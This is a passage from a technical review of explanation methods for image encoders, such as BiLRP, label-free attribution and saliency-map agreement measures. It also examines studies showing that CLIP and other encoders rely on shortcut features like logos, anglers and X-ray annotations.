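To compute it, researchers run LRP from unit $m$ back to the pixels of each image, which gives one map per image. The outer product, $\otimes$, multiplies every value in one map by every value in the other, producing a table with one entry for each pair of locations. They repeat this for every unit and add up the tables. If the network uses ReLU layers and has no bias terms (constants added inside the network), the entries of the summed table add up exactly to the similarity.

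The table can distinguish encoders that give the same similarity score. For example, two images might each contain an object patch and a logo patch, both with a value of 1. Encoder A has two units, equal to 2 × object and 1 × logo, so it represents both images as (2, 1). Encoder B has units equal to 1 × object and 2 × logo, so it represents both images as (1, 2). The similarity between the images is 5 for both encoders, but the table shows that the object contributes 2 × 2 = 4 for A and 1 × 1 = 1 for B, with the logo contributing the rest.

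For A's object unit, the LRP map of each image gives 2 to the object and 0 to the logo. The outer product therefore gives 2 × 2 = 4 to the pair of objects and 0 to every other pair. The remaining entries follow the same way.

| Patch in image 1 | Patch in image 2 | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| object | object | 4 | 1 |
| object | logo | 0 | 0 |
| logo | object | 0 | 0 |
| logo | logo | 1 | 4 |
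| **Similarity** | | **5** | **5** |

Encoders A and B both give the first two images a similarity of 5. The objects contribute 4 of the 5 in A, while the logos contribute 4 in B. A third image that contains the logo but no object has a similarity to the first image of 1 in A and 4 in B.

The mixed pairs, which match the object in one image with the logo in the other, are zero only because each unit responds to a single patch. A unit that added the object and logo together would give all four pairs a value of 1. Two separate heatmaps could not show these connections.

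Tracing similarities in real encoders requires some shortcuts. Eberle and colleagues did this for VGG-16, a convolutional network trained with labels. Its last feature layer has 8,192 numbers for a 128 × 128-pixel image, and BiLRP needs two LRP maps per number, or 16,384 maps for one pair of images. The researchers reduced this to 200 maps by adding a layer that randomly mixes the activations down to 100 numbers, and then pooled the results over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues also combine pixels into patches, and they leave connections close to zero out of their drawings, so a missing line can mean a weak connection.

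Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a problem with a known answer. They trained a small network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, which it learned to do almost perfectly, and checked whether BiLRP's explanations connected the matching digits. The explanations were closer to the true matches than those from three simpler methods. This result supports BiLRP, but the network had only two hidden layers before its output features.

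For pairs of face photographs, BiLRP traced the similarity in VGG-16's last feature layer mainly to the eyes or nose, and the similarity in an earlier layer to more of the face. The researchers suspected that the last layer had lost details needed to recognize people, and linear classifiers trained on the two layers supported this. On a set of 605 people, accuracy was 62% with the earlier layer and 19% with the last one.

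Other methods explain similarity without LRP. Integrated Jacobians extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of inputs, and *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses it to connect parts of an image with parts of a text in CLIP. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) maps both what makes two images more similar and what makes them less similar. For images of a bee and a fly, the wings increase the similarity and the bee's stripes reduce it.

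Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022), in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, criticize BiLRP because users have to know which LRP rule suits which layer, and new kinds of layer need new rules. They use occlusion instead, but find that covering part of one image may barely lower the similarity, since the surroundings still match the other image, so they cover random parts of both images at once.

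All these explanations depend on which two images are compared. An encoder may match two garbage trucks by their logos and match one of them to a third truck by its shape, so a few striking pairs do not show how often it relies on logos or on shape. A high similarity between two images also does not determine a probe's answer, because the probe can weight the encoder's units quite differently from the similarity measure.

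### Maps without a class or a second image

With the second image fixed, its representation plays the same part in the dot product as a probe's weights do in a class score. Crabbé and van der Schaar's label-free feature importance uses the image's own representation as the fixed one. They define a new function that takes any image $\tilde{x}$ and compares it with the original image $x$,

$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \sum_m \phi_m(x)\, \phi_m(\tilde{x})$$

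and apply an ordinary attribution method to $g_x$ at the point $\tilde{x} = x$. Units that are more active for this image count for more, and inactive units drop out. With Integrated Gradients, the attributions add up to the squared length of the representation, $\sum_m \phi_m(x)^2$, minus a constant that depends on the baseline.

For encoder A in the example, $g_x$ is 4 × object + 1 × logo. With a blank image as the baseline, the object gets a score of 4 and the logo a score of 1. For encoder B, the scores are 1 and 4. The map of these scores shows which parts of the image account for its representation as a whole. To check their maps, Crabbé and van der Schaar hid the highest-scoring pixels and found that the representation moved much further than when they hid random ones, including in a SimCLR encoder trained on small photographs.

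LaFAM requires even less computation. Karjauv and Albayrak (2024), in *LaFAM*, simply average the activation maps of a convolutional layer:

$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A^k_{ij}$$

They then rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. The resulting map shows where the layer's filters are most active on average. Every filter gets the same weight, so the map can highlight several objects at once, whereas Grad-CAM mainly highlights regions relevant to the class being explained.

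Tucker saliency maps give the filters unequal weights but still use no labels. Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, treat the activation maps as a three-dimensional block of numbers, with one dimension for the filters and two for position. A Tucker decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, finds the combination of filters that captures the most variation in the block. The weights $w_k$ in that combination give the map

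$$M_{ij} = \Big|\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big|$$

which they also rescale to run from 0 to 1. It shows where the strongest shared pattern of activity lies. A "multivector" version adds maps for the weaker patterns, in proportion to their strength.

A classifier may not rely on the features that respond most strongly to an image. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest activation map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on a car, but when they covered different parts of the picture, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. LaFAM and Tucker maps do not reflect how later layers or a probe use the activity, so they could highlight the text in a case like this. They are more useful for finding features that a probe might use than for showing which ones it does use.

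### Measuring how well two maps agree

Numerical measures make it possible to compare maps over thousands of images. Top-k overlap takes the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in each map and gives the share that the two sets have in common. If $T_k(M)$ is the set for map $M$, the overlap is

$$\frac{|T_k(M_1) \cap T_k(M_2)|}{k}$$

If two maps each select $k$ of an image's $n$ pixels at random, they share a fraction $k/n$ of their selected pixels on average, so an overlap of 10% is no more than chance would produce when $k$ is a tenth of $n$.

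Intersection over union (IoU) compares two regions $B$ and $S$. It divides the area they share by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap S|}{|B \cup S|}$$

Researchers first turn a heatmap into a region by keeping only the pixels with values above a threshold. They can then compare that region with one from another heatmap or with a hand-drawn outline of the object.

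The energy pointing game, which Gairola and colleagues use, needs no threshold. It measures the share of all positive attribution that falls inside a box around the object:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} \max(M_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(M_i, 0)}$$

A uniform map would score 60% if the box filled 60% of the image, so scores are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the box.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same two maps. Suppose two encoders produce the following values for a four-patch image in which the object's box covers only patch 1.

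| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Map 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The top two patches are the same in both maps, so the top-2 overlap is 100%. A threshold of half the maximum selects the same two patches, so the IoU is also 100%. But the share of attribution inside the box is 50% for map 1 and 30% for map 2, and the correlation between the maps is 0.38. With $k = 3$ instead of 2, the overlap falls to two thirds.

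Crabbé and van der Schaar measured the correlation between maps from four encoders of handwritten digits. Three encoders learned without labels, by reconstructing images, removing noise or filling in missing parts, and the fourth was part of a digit classifier. The average correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.44 across all pairs and from 0.32 to 0.44 for pairs that included the classifier, so training with labels changed the maps about as much as switching between unlabeled tasks did. The study doesn't compare encoders trained on the same task from different random seeds, which would show how much the maps vary when the task stays the same. It also doesn't match the encoders for accuracy.

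Agreement with a box or outline also depends on how the researcher makes the map. Bouayed and colleagues applied two methods to the same five self-supervised encoders. The average IoU with the objects' outlines was 21% to 26% for EigenCAM, the older method, and 28% to 40% for Tucker saliency maps. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is more accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a classifier may really use an object's surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. A correct map would then put some of the attribution outside the box, which would lower its score.

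### Where an encoder responds and what it responds to

Even a perfect attribution map shows only where the important pixels are, and the same pixels can contain several image features. Two encoders may both highlight a dog, one because of its fur and the other because of its outline. Their maps could overlap heavily and have the same share of attribution inside the dog's bounding box, yet the encoders would respond differently to a shaved dog or a dog-shaped cushion.

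Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a picture that their network labels "tiger cat". It highlighted the cat but did not show why the network chose that kind of cat. When they combined it with a pixel-level method, the stripes and pointed ears stood out. Higher resolution helps to separate features in different places, such as a dog's outline and the fur within it, but it can't separate the fur's colour from its texture, because both are in the same pixels.

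In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) start from the representations instead of the images to find what makes two images similar to an encoder. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each representation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called concepts. To measure how much a concept matters to the similarity of two images, they subtract it from each image's representation in turn and add up the resulting drops in similarity. They then interpret the concept by inspecting the image crops that activate it most strongly.

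Removing a concept avoids some of the side effects of occlusion. Roberts and colleagues tested this on collages of four small pictures, using six encoders that included DINOv2, SigLIP and a ResNet-50. For every encoder, removing a concept produced representations more like those of ordinary images than covering one of the pictures did. They also report that a linear model predicted similarity from the concept scores with an average $R^2$ above 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. The scores therefore contain most of the information about how similar two images are, but someone still has to interpret the crops to decide what each concept means. If every crop shows a striped shirt, the concept could be stripes, shirts or a particular fabric.

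To tell these apart, researchers have to vary one property while keeping the others the same. For the dog, they could replace the fur with another texture, keep the outline, and measure how much the representation or the probe's answer changes.

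## Similarity explanations of CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and supervised networks

The truck experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues is part of a larger study of four encoders. The researchers first used BiLRP's similarity explanations to look for suspicious features. They then measured accuracy on images in which the suspected feature no longer indicated the class. They released the study as a preprint in August 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2025.

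### Encoders, tasks and accuracy

All four encoders are versions of ResNet-50, so their architectures are similar. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and OpenAI's CLIP were trained without class labels, while the fourth encoder is a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. The researchers trained two linear classifiers on each frozen encoder, one for eight ImageNet classes of truck, such as garbage truck, tow truck and fire engine, and one for 16 classes of fish, from goldfish to great white shark. Both tasks favour the supervised encoder, because it had already learned to tell all 24 classes apart during its ImageNet training.

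The preprint gives the following accuracies in percent. For the "logo" column, the researchers pasted a printed logo onto every truck image. The last two columns cover the fish images with and without people.

| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks, logo | Fish | Fish, people | Fish, no people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |
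| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

The accuracies of CLIP and the supervised encoder differ by 1.2 points on trucks, which is five of the 400 test images, and by 0.3 points on fish. Barlow Twins and SimCLR, which were trained on images alone, are less accurate. Barlow Twins is more than three points behind the supervised encoder on each task, and SimCLR is nine points behind on trucks and four on fish. Therefore, only the comparison between CLIP, which learned from captions, and the supervised encoder holds accuracy nearly constant.

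The supplement's text and table give different truck scores. The text lists CLIP at 86.6%, the supervised encoder at 85.7%, Barlow Twins at 82.9% and SimCLR at 77.7%, while the table agrees with the main paper. Both versions rank the encoders in the same order, with CLIP about one percentage point ahead of the supervised encoder.

### The logo on the garbage trucks

BiLRP traced much of the similarity that CLIP computed between two photographs of garbage trucks to a printed logo in the lower left corner of both pictures, whereas for SimCLR and Barlow Twins it traced the similarity to the trucks.

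The supervised encoder's similarity maps appear only in the supplement. They also connect truck with truck, but less precisely. Kauffmann and colleagues note that the encoder fails to separate distinct parts such as the wheels and the roof. Units that respond to any part of a garbage truck would produce such connections, and training with a single label per photograph does little to make a network distinguish the parts. So the supervised and self-supervised encoders all ignore the logo, but they may represent the truck differently.

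Heatmaps showed that CLIP's truck classifier responded to the logo while the other three largely did not, the same contrast as in the similarity maps. The researchers also plotted the representations with t-SNE, which places similar representations close together. With CLIP, the images with an added logo formed separate clusters. With the other encoders, the logo seemed to play no significant role.

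Pasting in the logo tested these observations. It made 18 of CLIP's 340 correct answers wrong, and no more than two of any other encoder's.

Of CLIP's 78 errors on the logo images, 43 (55.1%) were "garbage truck", a class whose photographs often contain such a logo. For each of the other encoders, that share was below 15%. If the logo had merely interfered with recognition, for instance by covering part of the truck, CLIP's errors would have been spread over several classes.

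The logo's effect is also limited. Of the 400 images, 350 show trucks other than garbage trucks, and CLIP's classifier labeled at most 43 of these (12%) as garbage trucks. The classifier relies on the logo as one feature among several, and the rest of the picture usually outweighs it. Kauffmann and colleagues describe CLIP as the worst performer on the logo images, but in their table it is second best, behind the supervised encoder.

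### Removing the features that respond to text

The researchers then tried to repair CLIP itself instead of the classifier. In an early layer, they removed the feature maps (the grids of filter responses) that reacted most strongly to text. The table shows the accuracy of truck classifiers built on the reduced encoder.

| Feature maps removed | Trucks | Trucks, logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
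| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing one map recovered most of the lost accuracy, and removing five recovered all of it. Removing 20 lowered accuracy on the ordinary images by almost four points, presumably because some of those maps also carried information about trucks.

This is good evidence that the logo affected CLIP's answers through features that respond to text. Classifiers without those features scored just as high on the original images, although Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's high score on trucks partly to the logo. CLIP's classifier used the logo because it was available, but would have matched the supervised encoder's accuracy without it.

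*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a later repair for vision transformers, tested on CLIP models whose answers change when someone writes a misleading word on the picture. The researchers trained a linear probe on every layer to identify the written word. The probes did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% accuracy at the end. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. The researchers looked for heads that gave unusually high weight to the part of the image with text, then switched off the contribution of some of these heads to the CLS token.

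Switching off at most a tenth of the attention heads raised accuracy on images with misleading words by up to 22 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 100 ImageNet classes by less than one point. Kauffmann and colleagues removed features from an early layer, whereas Hufe and colleagues found that the identity of a word emerges late. The two results may be consistent if early layers detect lettering and later ones identify the word, although the networks also differ in design. In both cases, a small part of the encoder accounts for much of the effect of text, and most tasks without text hardly need that part.

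### People in the photographs of fish

Many of ImageNet's fish photographs show anglers holding up their catch. For pairs of these photographs, BiLRP attributed the similarity mainly to the people for CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, the three encoders trained without class labels. CLIP responded especially to faces, and the other two to bodies. Heatmaps of the fish classifiers showed a similar pattern, with only the supervised encoder's classifier focusing clearly on the fish in photographs of coho salmon.

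To test whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to select the test images that contain people. Anglers pose with some fish species much more often than with others, so the researchers down-weighted the common species so that none counted for more than ten images. In the resulting subset, a person's presence should no longer help much in identifying the fish.

All four encoders scored lower on this subset than on the full test set. CLIP lost 2.7 points, the supervised encoder 2.0, SimCLR 3.6 and Barlow Twins 7.5. The losses of CLIP and the supervised encoder, which have matched accuracy, differ by only 0.7 points, although their heatmaps look quite different.

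The drops are hard to interpret, because all four encoders also scored below their overall accuracy on the images without people. In a plain split of the test set, the overall accuracy would lie between the accuracies on the two parts, so the weighting of the species must account for some of the drop. CLIP was 1.3 points more accurate on images with people than on those without, the supervised encoder 2.3 and SimCLR 0.2, while Barlow Twins was 5.5 points less accurate. This comparison is also rough, because the two groups contain different mixtures of species.

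The errors give some further support. On the images with people, more than 70% of the errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins were predictions of one of the six species that most often appear with people, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder. If errors were spread evenly over the 16 classes, these six would account for between a third and two fifths of them, so the supervised encoder's errors are also concentrated in these species, but less strongly. Some of these fish species look alike, which could explain part of the concentration.

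The t-SNE plots also do not distinguish the supervised encoder from the other three. With every encoder, images containing people lay close together. All four may represent people, or they may merely group images of salmon, some of which include the anglers posing with them.

The fish test is also weaker than the truck test because the researchers selected existing photographs with people in them, whereas they added the logo to otherwise unchanged pictures. A fish in an angler's hands is out of the water and often seen from the side, which may make it easier or harder to recognize whether or not the encoder responds to the angler. Editing the person out of each photograph, or replacing the fish and leaving the person, would have separated these possibilities. The fish experiment is reasonable evidence that Barlow Twins relies on people, but almost no evidence that the two encoders with equal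 accuracy differ in that reliance, whatever the heatmaps show.

### Random crops and captions as possible causes

Kauffmann and colleagues trace these features to the training methods more than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two random crops of one photograph, and a feature helps only if it tends to appear in both. Suppose every crop is half as wide and half as high as the photograph and is equally likely to fall anywhere inside it. Every crop then contains the exact centre, but only one in 25 contains a point one tenth of the way in from the left and bottom edges, and only one pair in 625 has that point in both crops. A logo in the corner is therefore of little use for the task, while a person in the middle is very useful.

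Training on crops that favour the centre of the picture would explain why SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored the logo and responded to anglers. It explains less well why they responded to the angler rather than the fish, which is usually near the centre too. Perhaps the person fills more of the picture. The researchers inferred the cause from already trained encoders. Retraining one of them with larger crops, or with crops placed more often at the edges, would test it directly.

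The proposed explanation for CLIP's reliance on printed words and faces is that it was trained to match images with captions. Printed words can help pick out the right caption, and so can faces when captions name people.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, tested the part of this explanation that concerns text. They examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images, and found text in 54.6% of the images. In about 60% of those, at least one word in the image also appeared in the caption. When they painted over the text, CLIP's average image-caption similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over randomly placed areas of the same shapes lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the fall came from losing the text.

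They then trained a new CLIP model on 100 million pairs from the same collection, after removing every image in which they detected text. They tested how well it recognized written words by printing single words on plain backgrounds and computing the similarity of each image to its word. The average similarity was 0.163 for the new model, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a CLIP model trained on all of LAION-2B.

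Removing the images with text was evidently the main reason the new model had a lower reading score than OpenAI's. The new model was also less accurate on ImageNet (52.6% against 63.3%), so weaker training could in principle explain the lower score. But another CLIP model, trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs, had a reading score of 0.268 despite an ImageNet accuracy of only 17.6%.

All these models used the same loss function, which rewards an encoder for recognizing text in images only if the captions repeat that text. This goes against the claim by Kauffmann and colleagues that the causes lie less in the data than in the learning method, because the effect depends on both, at least for text.

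A test of newer encoders partly supports the explanation from captions. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) overlaid the word "husky" on pictures of cats and "church" on pictures of goldfish. Accuracy on the cat pictures fell by 42 points for a classifier on CLIP and by 16 points for one on SigLIP, which also learned from captions. On the goldfish pictures, it fell by 24 and 12 points. Accuracy did not fall with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, even though the researchers had trained the classifiers on pictures overlaid with their class names. They chose these two combinations because the effect was large, so the figures do not describe a typical case. They included no encoder trained on class labels.

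However, an encoder can learn to represent the meaning of printed words without captions. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed words on photographs. From the representation of each image, they subtracted that of the same photograph with the lettering scrambled, then found which words had the most similar resulting vectors. In the two largest DINOv3 encoders, the capital was among the ten nearest of 1,560 words for 60% of country names. A small CLIP model reached 55%, and no DINOv2 model exceeded 2%. Brand names from the same industry were also close together in the large DINOv3 models, about as often as in CLIP.

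DINOv3 learned this from images alone, presumably because related words occur in similar surroundings. The experiment measured what the encoders represent, not whether a truck classifier built on them would use a company's name. Still, an encoder trained without captions can't safely be assumed to ignore a logo, even though the results for DINOv2 might suggest that it would.

### The chest X-rays

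Kauffmann and colleagues also studied PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. Using BiLRP, they traced the similarity between X-rays from patients with COVID-19 to lettering and other annotations on the images instead of to the lungs. A linear classifier on PubMedCLIP detected the disease with 88.6% accuracy, with the positive and negative classes weighted equally.

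The researchers had combined two sources, as developers did early in the pandemic when images of the disease were scarce. One was an older collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which contained no cases of COVID-19. The other was a GitHub collection with both positive and negative images. The classifier got every NIH image right. On the GitHub images, its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported the disease in 10 of the 25 healthy cases (40%).

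A result in the supplement connects the similarity maps to these errors. The classifier was a support vector machine, whose score for an image $x$ can be written as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images $x_i$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \langle \phi(x), \phi(x_i) \rangle + \theta$$

Here $\langle \phi(x), \phi(x_i) \rangle$ is the dot product that BiLRP explains, $\alpha_i$ is a weight learned in training and $\theta$ is a constant. If the similarities depend on annotations, then annotations can affect every term of the score. Heatmaps showed that the classifier used annotations in the upper right corner, typical of the NIH images, as evidence against COVID-19. The healthy GitHub images had different annotations, so the classifier lacked this evidence and often classified them as COVID-19.

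BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an announcement by the Berlin institute behind the study, describes PubMedCLIP's reliance on text as inherited from CLIP. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare the two models on the X-rays. About 94% of the healthy training images came from the NIH and all of the positive ones from GitHub, so any encoder that preserved the source of an image would have given the classifier an easy shortcut. The experiment also had no supervised encoder trained on similar X-rays, so it cannot show whether labels would have helped.

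*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) compared a network trained on diagnoses with one trained on radiologists' reports. The two performed about equally well on chest X-rays without planted symbols, but the symbols misled the network trained on diagnoses far more.

### Separating the effect of labels from the effect of data

CLIP and the supervised ResNet-50 differ in training data as well as training method. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, while the supervised encoder learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million labeled photographs. The logo result therefore shows that encoders with nearly equal accuracy can rely on different features, but not that the absence of class labels caused the difference. CLIP may have learned to use logos because of its captions, because its images contained more text,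 or both.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins are usually trained on ImageNet without the labels, so their training data makes them a better comparison with the supervised encoder. The logo hardly affected either. If anything, this suggests that encoders trained on the same photographs behave similarly with or without labels, though SimCLR and Barlow Twins were less accurate.

Supervised networks can also learn to use the same kind of mark. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) computed heatmaps for VGG-16, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels, and grouped them by similarity. For the class "garbage truck", the pictures in one group all had the same watermark, and the heatmaps highlighted it. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge this finding, but their supervised ResNet-50, trained on the same labels, did not use the logo. Labels alone therefore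 do not determine whether a network uses it.

That ResNet-50 may still rely on other marks. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) added random strings of characters to 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how well each output of 20 supervised networks, including a ResNet-50, separated the marked pictures from the originals. Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than Latin letters, Hindi characters or numerals. Some ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, and the outputs for classes such as "carton", "monitor" and "broom" responded to them. The paper cites an earlier finding that adding such a watermark lowers ImageNet accuracy by 10.6% on average. CLIP lost less than that to the logo, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Testing the truck classifiers with a Chinese watermark as well as the Latin logo would have shown more fairly how much each encoder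 relies on printed marks.

The paper and its supplement show similarity maps for selected pairs, mostly garbage trucks and coho salmon, which illustrate what an encoder can do but not how often it does it. The accuracy tests make up for this for the logo, but much less for the people. The study also uses only one trained network for each method, so a difference of two or three points between encoders could come from the random seed, as it did among the ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

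Training the encoders on the same images would remove the largest of these uncertainties. When Liu and colleagues did this for CLIP and DINO, CLIP still captured text better, which suggests that captions matter. The corresponding experiment for the truck classifiers would be to train three ResNet-50s on the same captioned and labeled photographs, one with the captions, one with the class labels and one with the images alone. Training each with several seeds and pasting the same logos on the test images would show how much of the 4.5-point drop is due to the captions.

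## Saliency maps and single neurons in contrastive and supervised networks

Researchers have compared heatmaps from contrastive and supervised networks since at least 2020, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some report that contrastive networks respond to small parts of an object, while others report that they respond to a wider area of the image than supervised networks do. Most of these studies have no test like the logo pasted on the trucks, so their maps are only clues to what the networks rely on.

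### What single units respond to

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a method for labeling each unit of a convolutional network, usually one filter, with the concept it responds to. Researchers run the network on images in which people have outlined many concepts, such as objects, parts and textures. They mark the regions where a unit responds most strongly and compute the intersection over union (IoU) of those regions with each concept's outlines. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label if that IoU is large enough. For example, if a unit responds exactly to dogs' heads, and the head takes up a quarter of the dog, the IoU is 1 with "head" and 0.25 with "dog", so the unit counts as a part detector.

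The self-supervised networks in that first study had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The training task also affected which detectors a network learned. A network trained to colour greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors, because its input images had no colour. These networks predate SimCLR and MoCo, so the result provides little evidence about contrastive encoders.

*Contrasting contrastive and supervised models interpretability* (You, 2021), a master's thesis at MIT, applied network dissection to a contrastive network and an equivalent supervised one. Units in the contrastive network tended to respond to part of an object, such as the top half of a dog or the left half of a person, while units in the supervised network tended to respond to the whole dog or person. The contrastive representations were also less sparse, meaning more of their numbers were active for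 a typical image.

Random cropping could explain the part detectors. According to *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (2023), a crop often shows only part of an object, so the encoder learns to represent parts, and an extra network used only in training learns to get from the part to the whole. In the paper's comparison of several ready-made encoders, the supervised encoder was best at recognizing objects, but most of the contrastive and masked-image encoders beat it at recognizing parts. This comparison fits You's result and does not depend on labelling units, but the encoders' accuracy differed on both tasks.

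However, a linear probe can add the activations of a unit for the top half of a dog and a unit for the bottom half, and get the same score as from a single whole-dog unit. Classifiers built on two encoders with very different units could therefore rely on the same pixels. This matters more when representations are less sparse, because each unit then contributes less to the output.

### How much of the image affects the representation

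Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020), in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, compared 13 self-supervised encoders with one supervised encoder. All were ResNet-50s that had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, and only the supervised one had used the labels. The researchers moved a 10 × 10-pixel mask over each image and measured how far the representation moved. If $x_o$ is the image with the mask at position $o$, the map's value at pixel $i$ is the average over the 100 positions that cover it:

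$$M_i = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{o\,\ni\, i} d\big(\phi(x), \phi(x_o)\big)$$

Here $d$ is a distance that does not depend on the scale of the representation. The map is computed without a classifier, so it describes only the encoder. The spread of each map is measured as the percentage of its pixels with values above the map's mean.

The table shows this spread for six of the encoders, along with their ImageNet accuracy and mean linear-probe score on 11 other datasets. InfoMin and PCL-v1 are also self-supervised methods.

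| Encoder | ImageNet | Other datasets | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 75.3 | 78.0 | 49.5 |
| SimCLR-v2 | 71.7 | 75.1 | 47.9 |
| Supervised | 77.2 | 73.8 | 43.9 |
| SimCLR-v1 | 69.3 | 72.6 | 46.1 |
| InfoMin | 73.0 | 72.2 | 43.7 |
| PCL-v1 | 61.5 | 56.7 | 41.4 |

The 13 self-supervised encoders have an average spread of 46.7%, about three points more than the supervised one. Eleven have wider maps than the supervised encoder, one of them by only 0.03 points. But the self-supervised encoders differ from each other by up to eight points. SimCLR-v1, SimCLR-v2 and InfoMin are within 1.6 points of the supervised encoder on the other datasets, and their spreads range from slightly below its spread to four points above it.

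It is hard to tell whether a three-point difference means much. The published maps cover one image from each of 15 datasets, each method is represented by one network, and the table of results gives no margin of error. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), who also explain representations by masking parts of the image, argue in *RELAX* that an estimate of uncertainty can be essential. Training also differed in more than the use of labels. The supervised network trained for 120 passes through the data, while the others trained for 200 to 1,000 passes on more strongly distorted images.

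Ericsson and colleagues also use saliency maps of a single aircraft photograph to explain why the supervised encoder did so poorly at telling aircraft models apart. The supervised encoder's map highlighted mainly the sky, while the self-supervised maps highlighted the aircraft. However, one map is poor evidence for what the supervised encoder relied on across the dataset. Eight of the 13 self-supervised encoders did worse than the supervised one on that task under the same linear probe, and after fine-tuning, the supervised network was the best of all 14.

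The same results qualify You's finding that contrastive representations transfer better to fine-grained tasks, such as telling similar car models apart. With a linear probe, the best self-supervised encoder scored more than ten points higher than the supervised one on both aircraft and cars. But with a nearest-centroid classifier and only 20 labelled images per class, the supervised encoder scored higher, by 6 points on aircraft and 12 on cars.

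Two other comparisons also found wider regions in contrastive networks, but by visual inspection. *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) used gradient maps. The supervised network's maps highlighted the object, whereas those of three contrastive networks, including MoCo, covered the whole image and tended to highlight the background. *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring* (2021) describes MoCo-v2's maps as spread over the whole image, including the background, while those of SupCon, a supervised network, stayed mostly on the labelled objects. SupCon also used a contrastive loss, but treated images of the same class as positives, so the comparison suggests that the lack of labels widened MoCo-v2's maps, although nobody measured the difference.

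None of these maps shows which property of a region matters. Ericsson and colleagues examined colour by reconstructing images from each encoder's features. The supervised encoder's reconstructions had cleaner colours, and they attribute this difference to the colour distortion in self-supervised training. The measured errors fit this explanation less well, because InfoMin's training also distorted colours, yet its errors were lower than the supervised encoder's in the red, green and blue channels.

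### Heatmaps after fine-tuning on wildlife photographs

Tendle and Hasan (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about width in *A Study of the Generalizability of Self-Supervised Representations*. They fine-tuned a Barlow Twins ResNet-50 and a supervised ResNet-50 on 757,000 images in 48 classes from Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of animal photographs taken by automatic cameras. The accuracies were close, at 92.8% for Barlow Twins and 91.9% for the supervised network.

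They then made heatmaps for the last convolutional layer with Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that masks the image with each activation map and weights the map by the resulting class score. They chose 24 images, four for each of six difficulties such as poor light or an animal at the edge of the frame. They describe the Barlow Twins maps as sharper and smaller than the supervised ones. On one zebra, the Barlow Twins map highlighted the stripes on the neck and upper front leg, while the supervised map covered almost the whole animal and some of the background.

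Tendle and Hasan argue that this sharper focus makes the network less sensitive to changes in an animal's position, size or surroundings, and therefore better at generalizing. Their evidence is weak, because they selected the images themselves and did not measure the size of the maps. In a more systematic test, they shifted, rotated, flipped and enlarged ten images of each of four kinds of animal. The two networks' confidence changed in much the same way, which is evidence against their argument.

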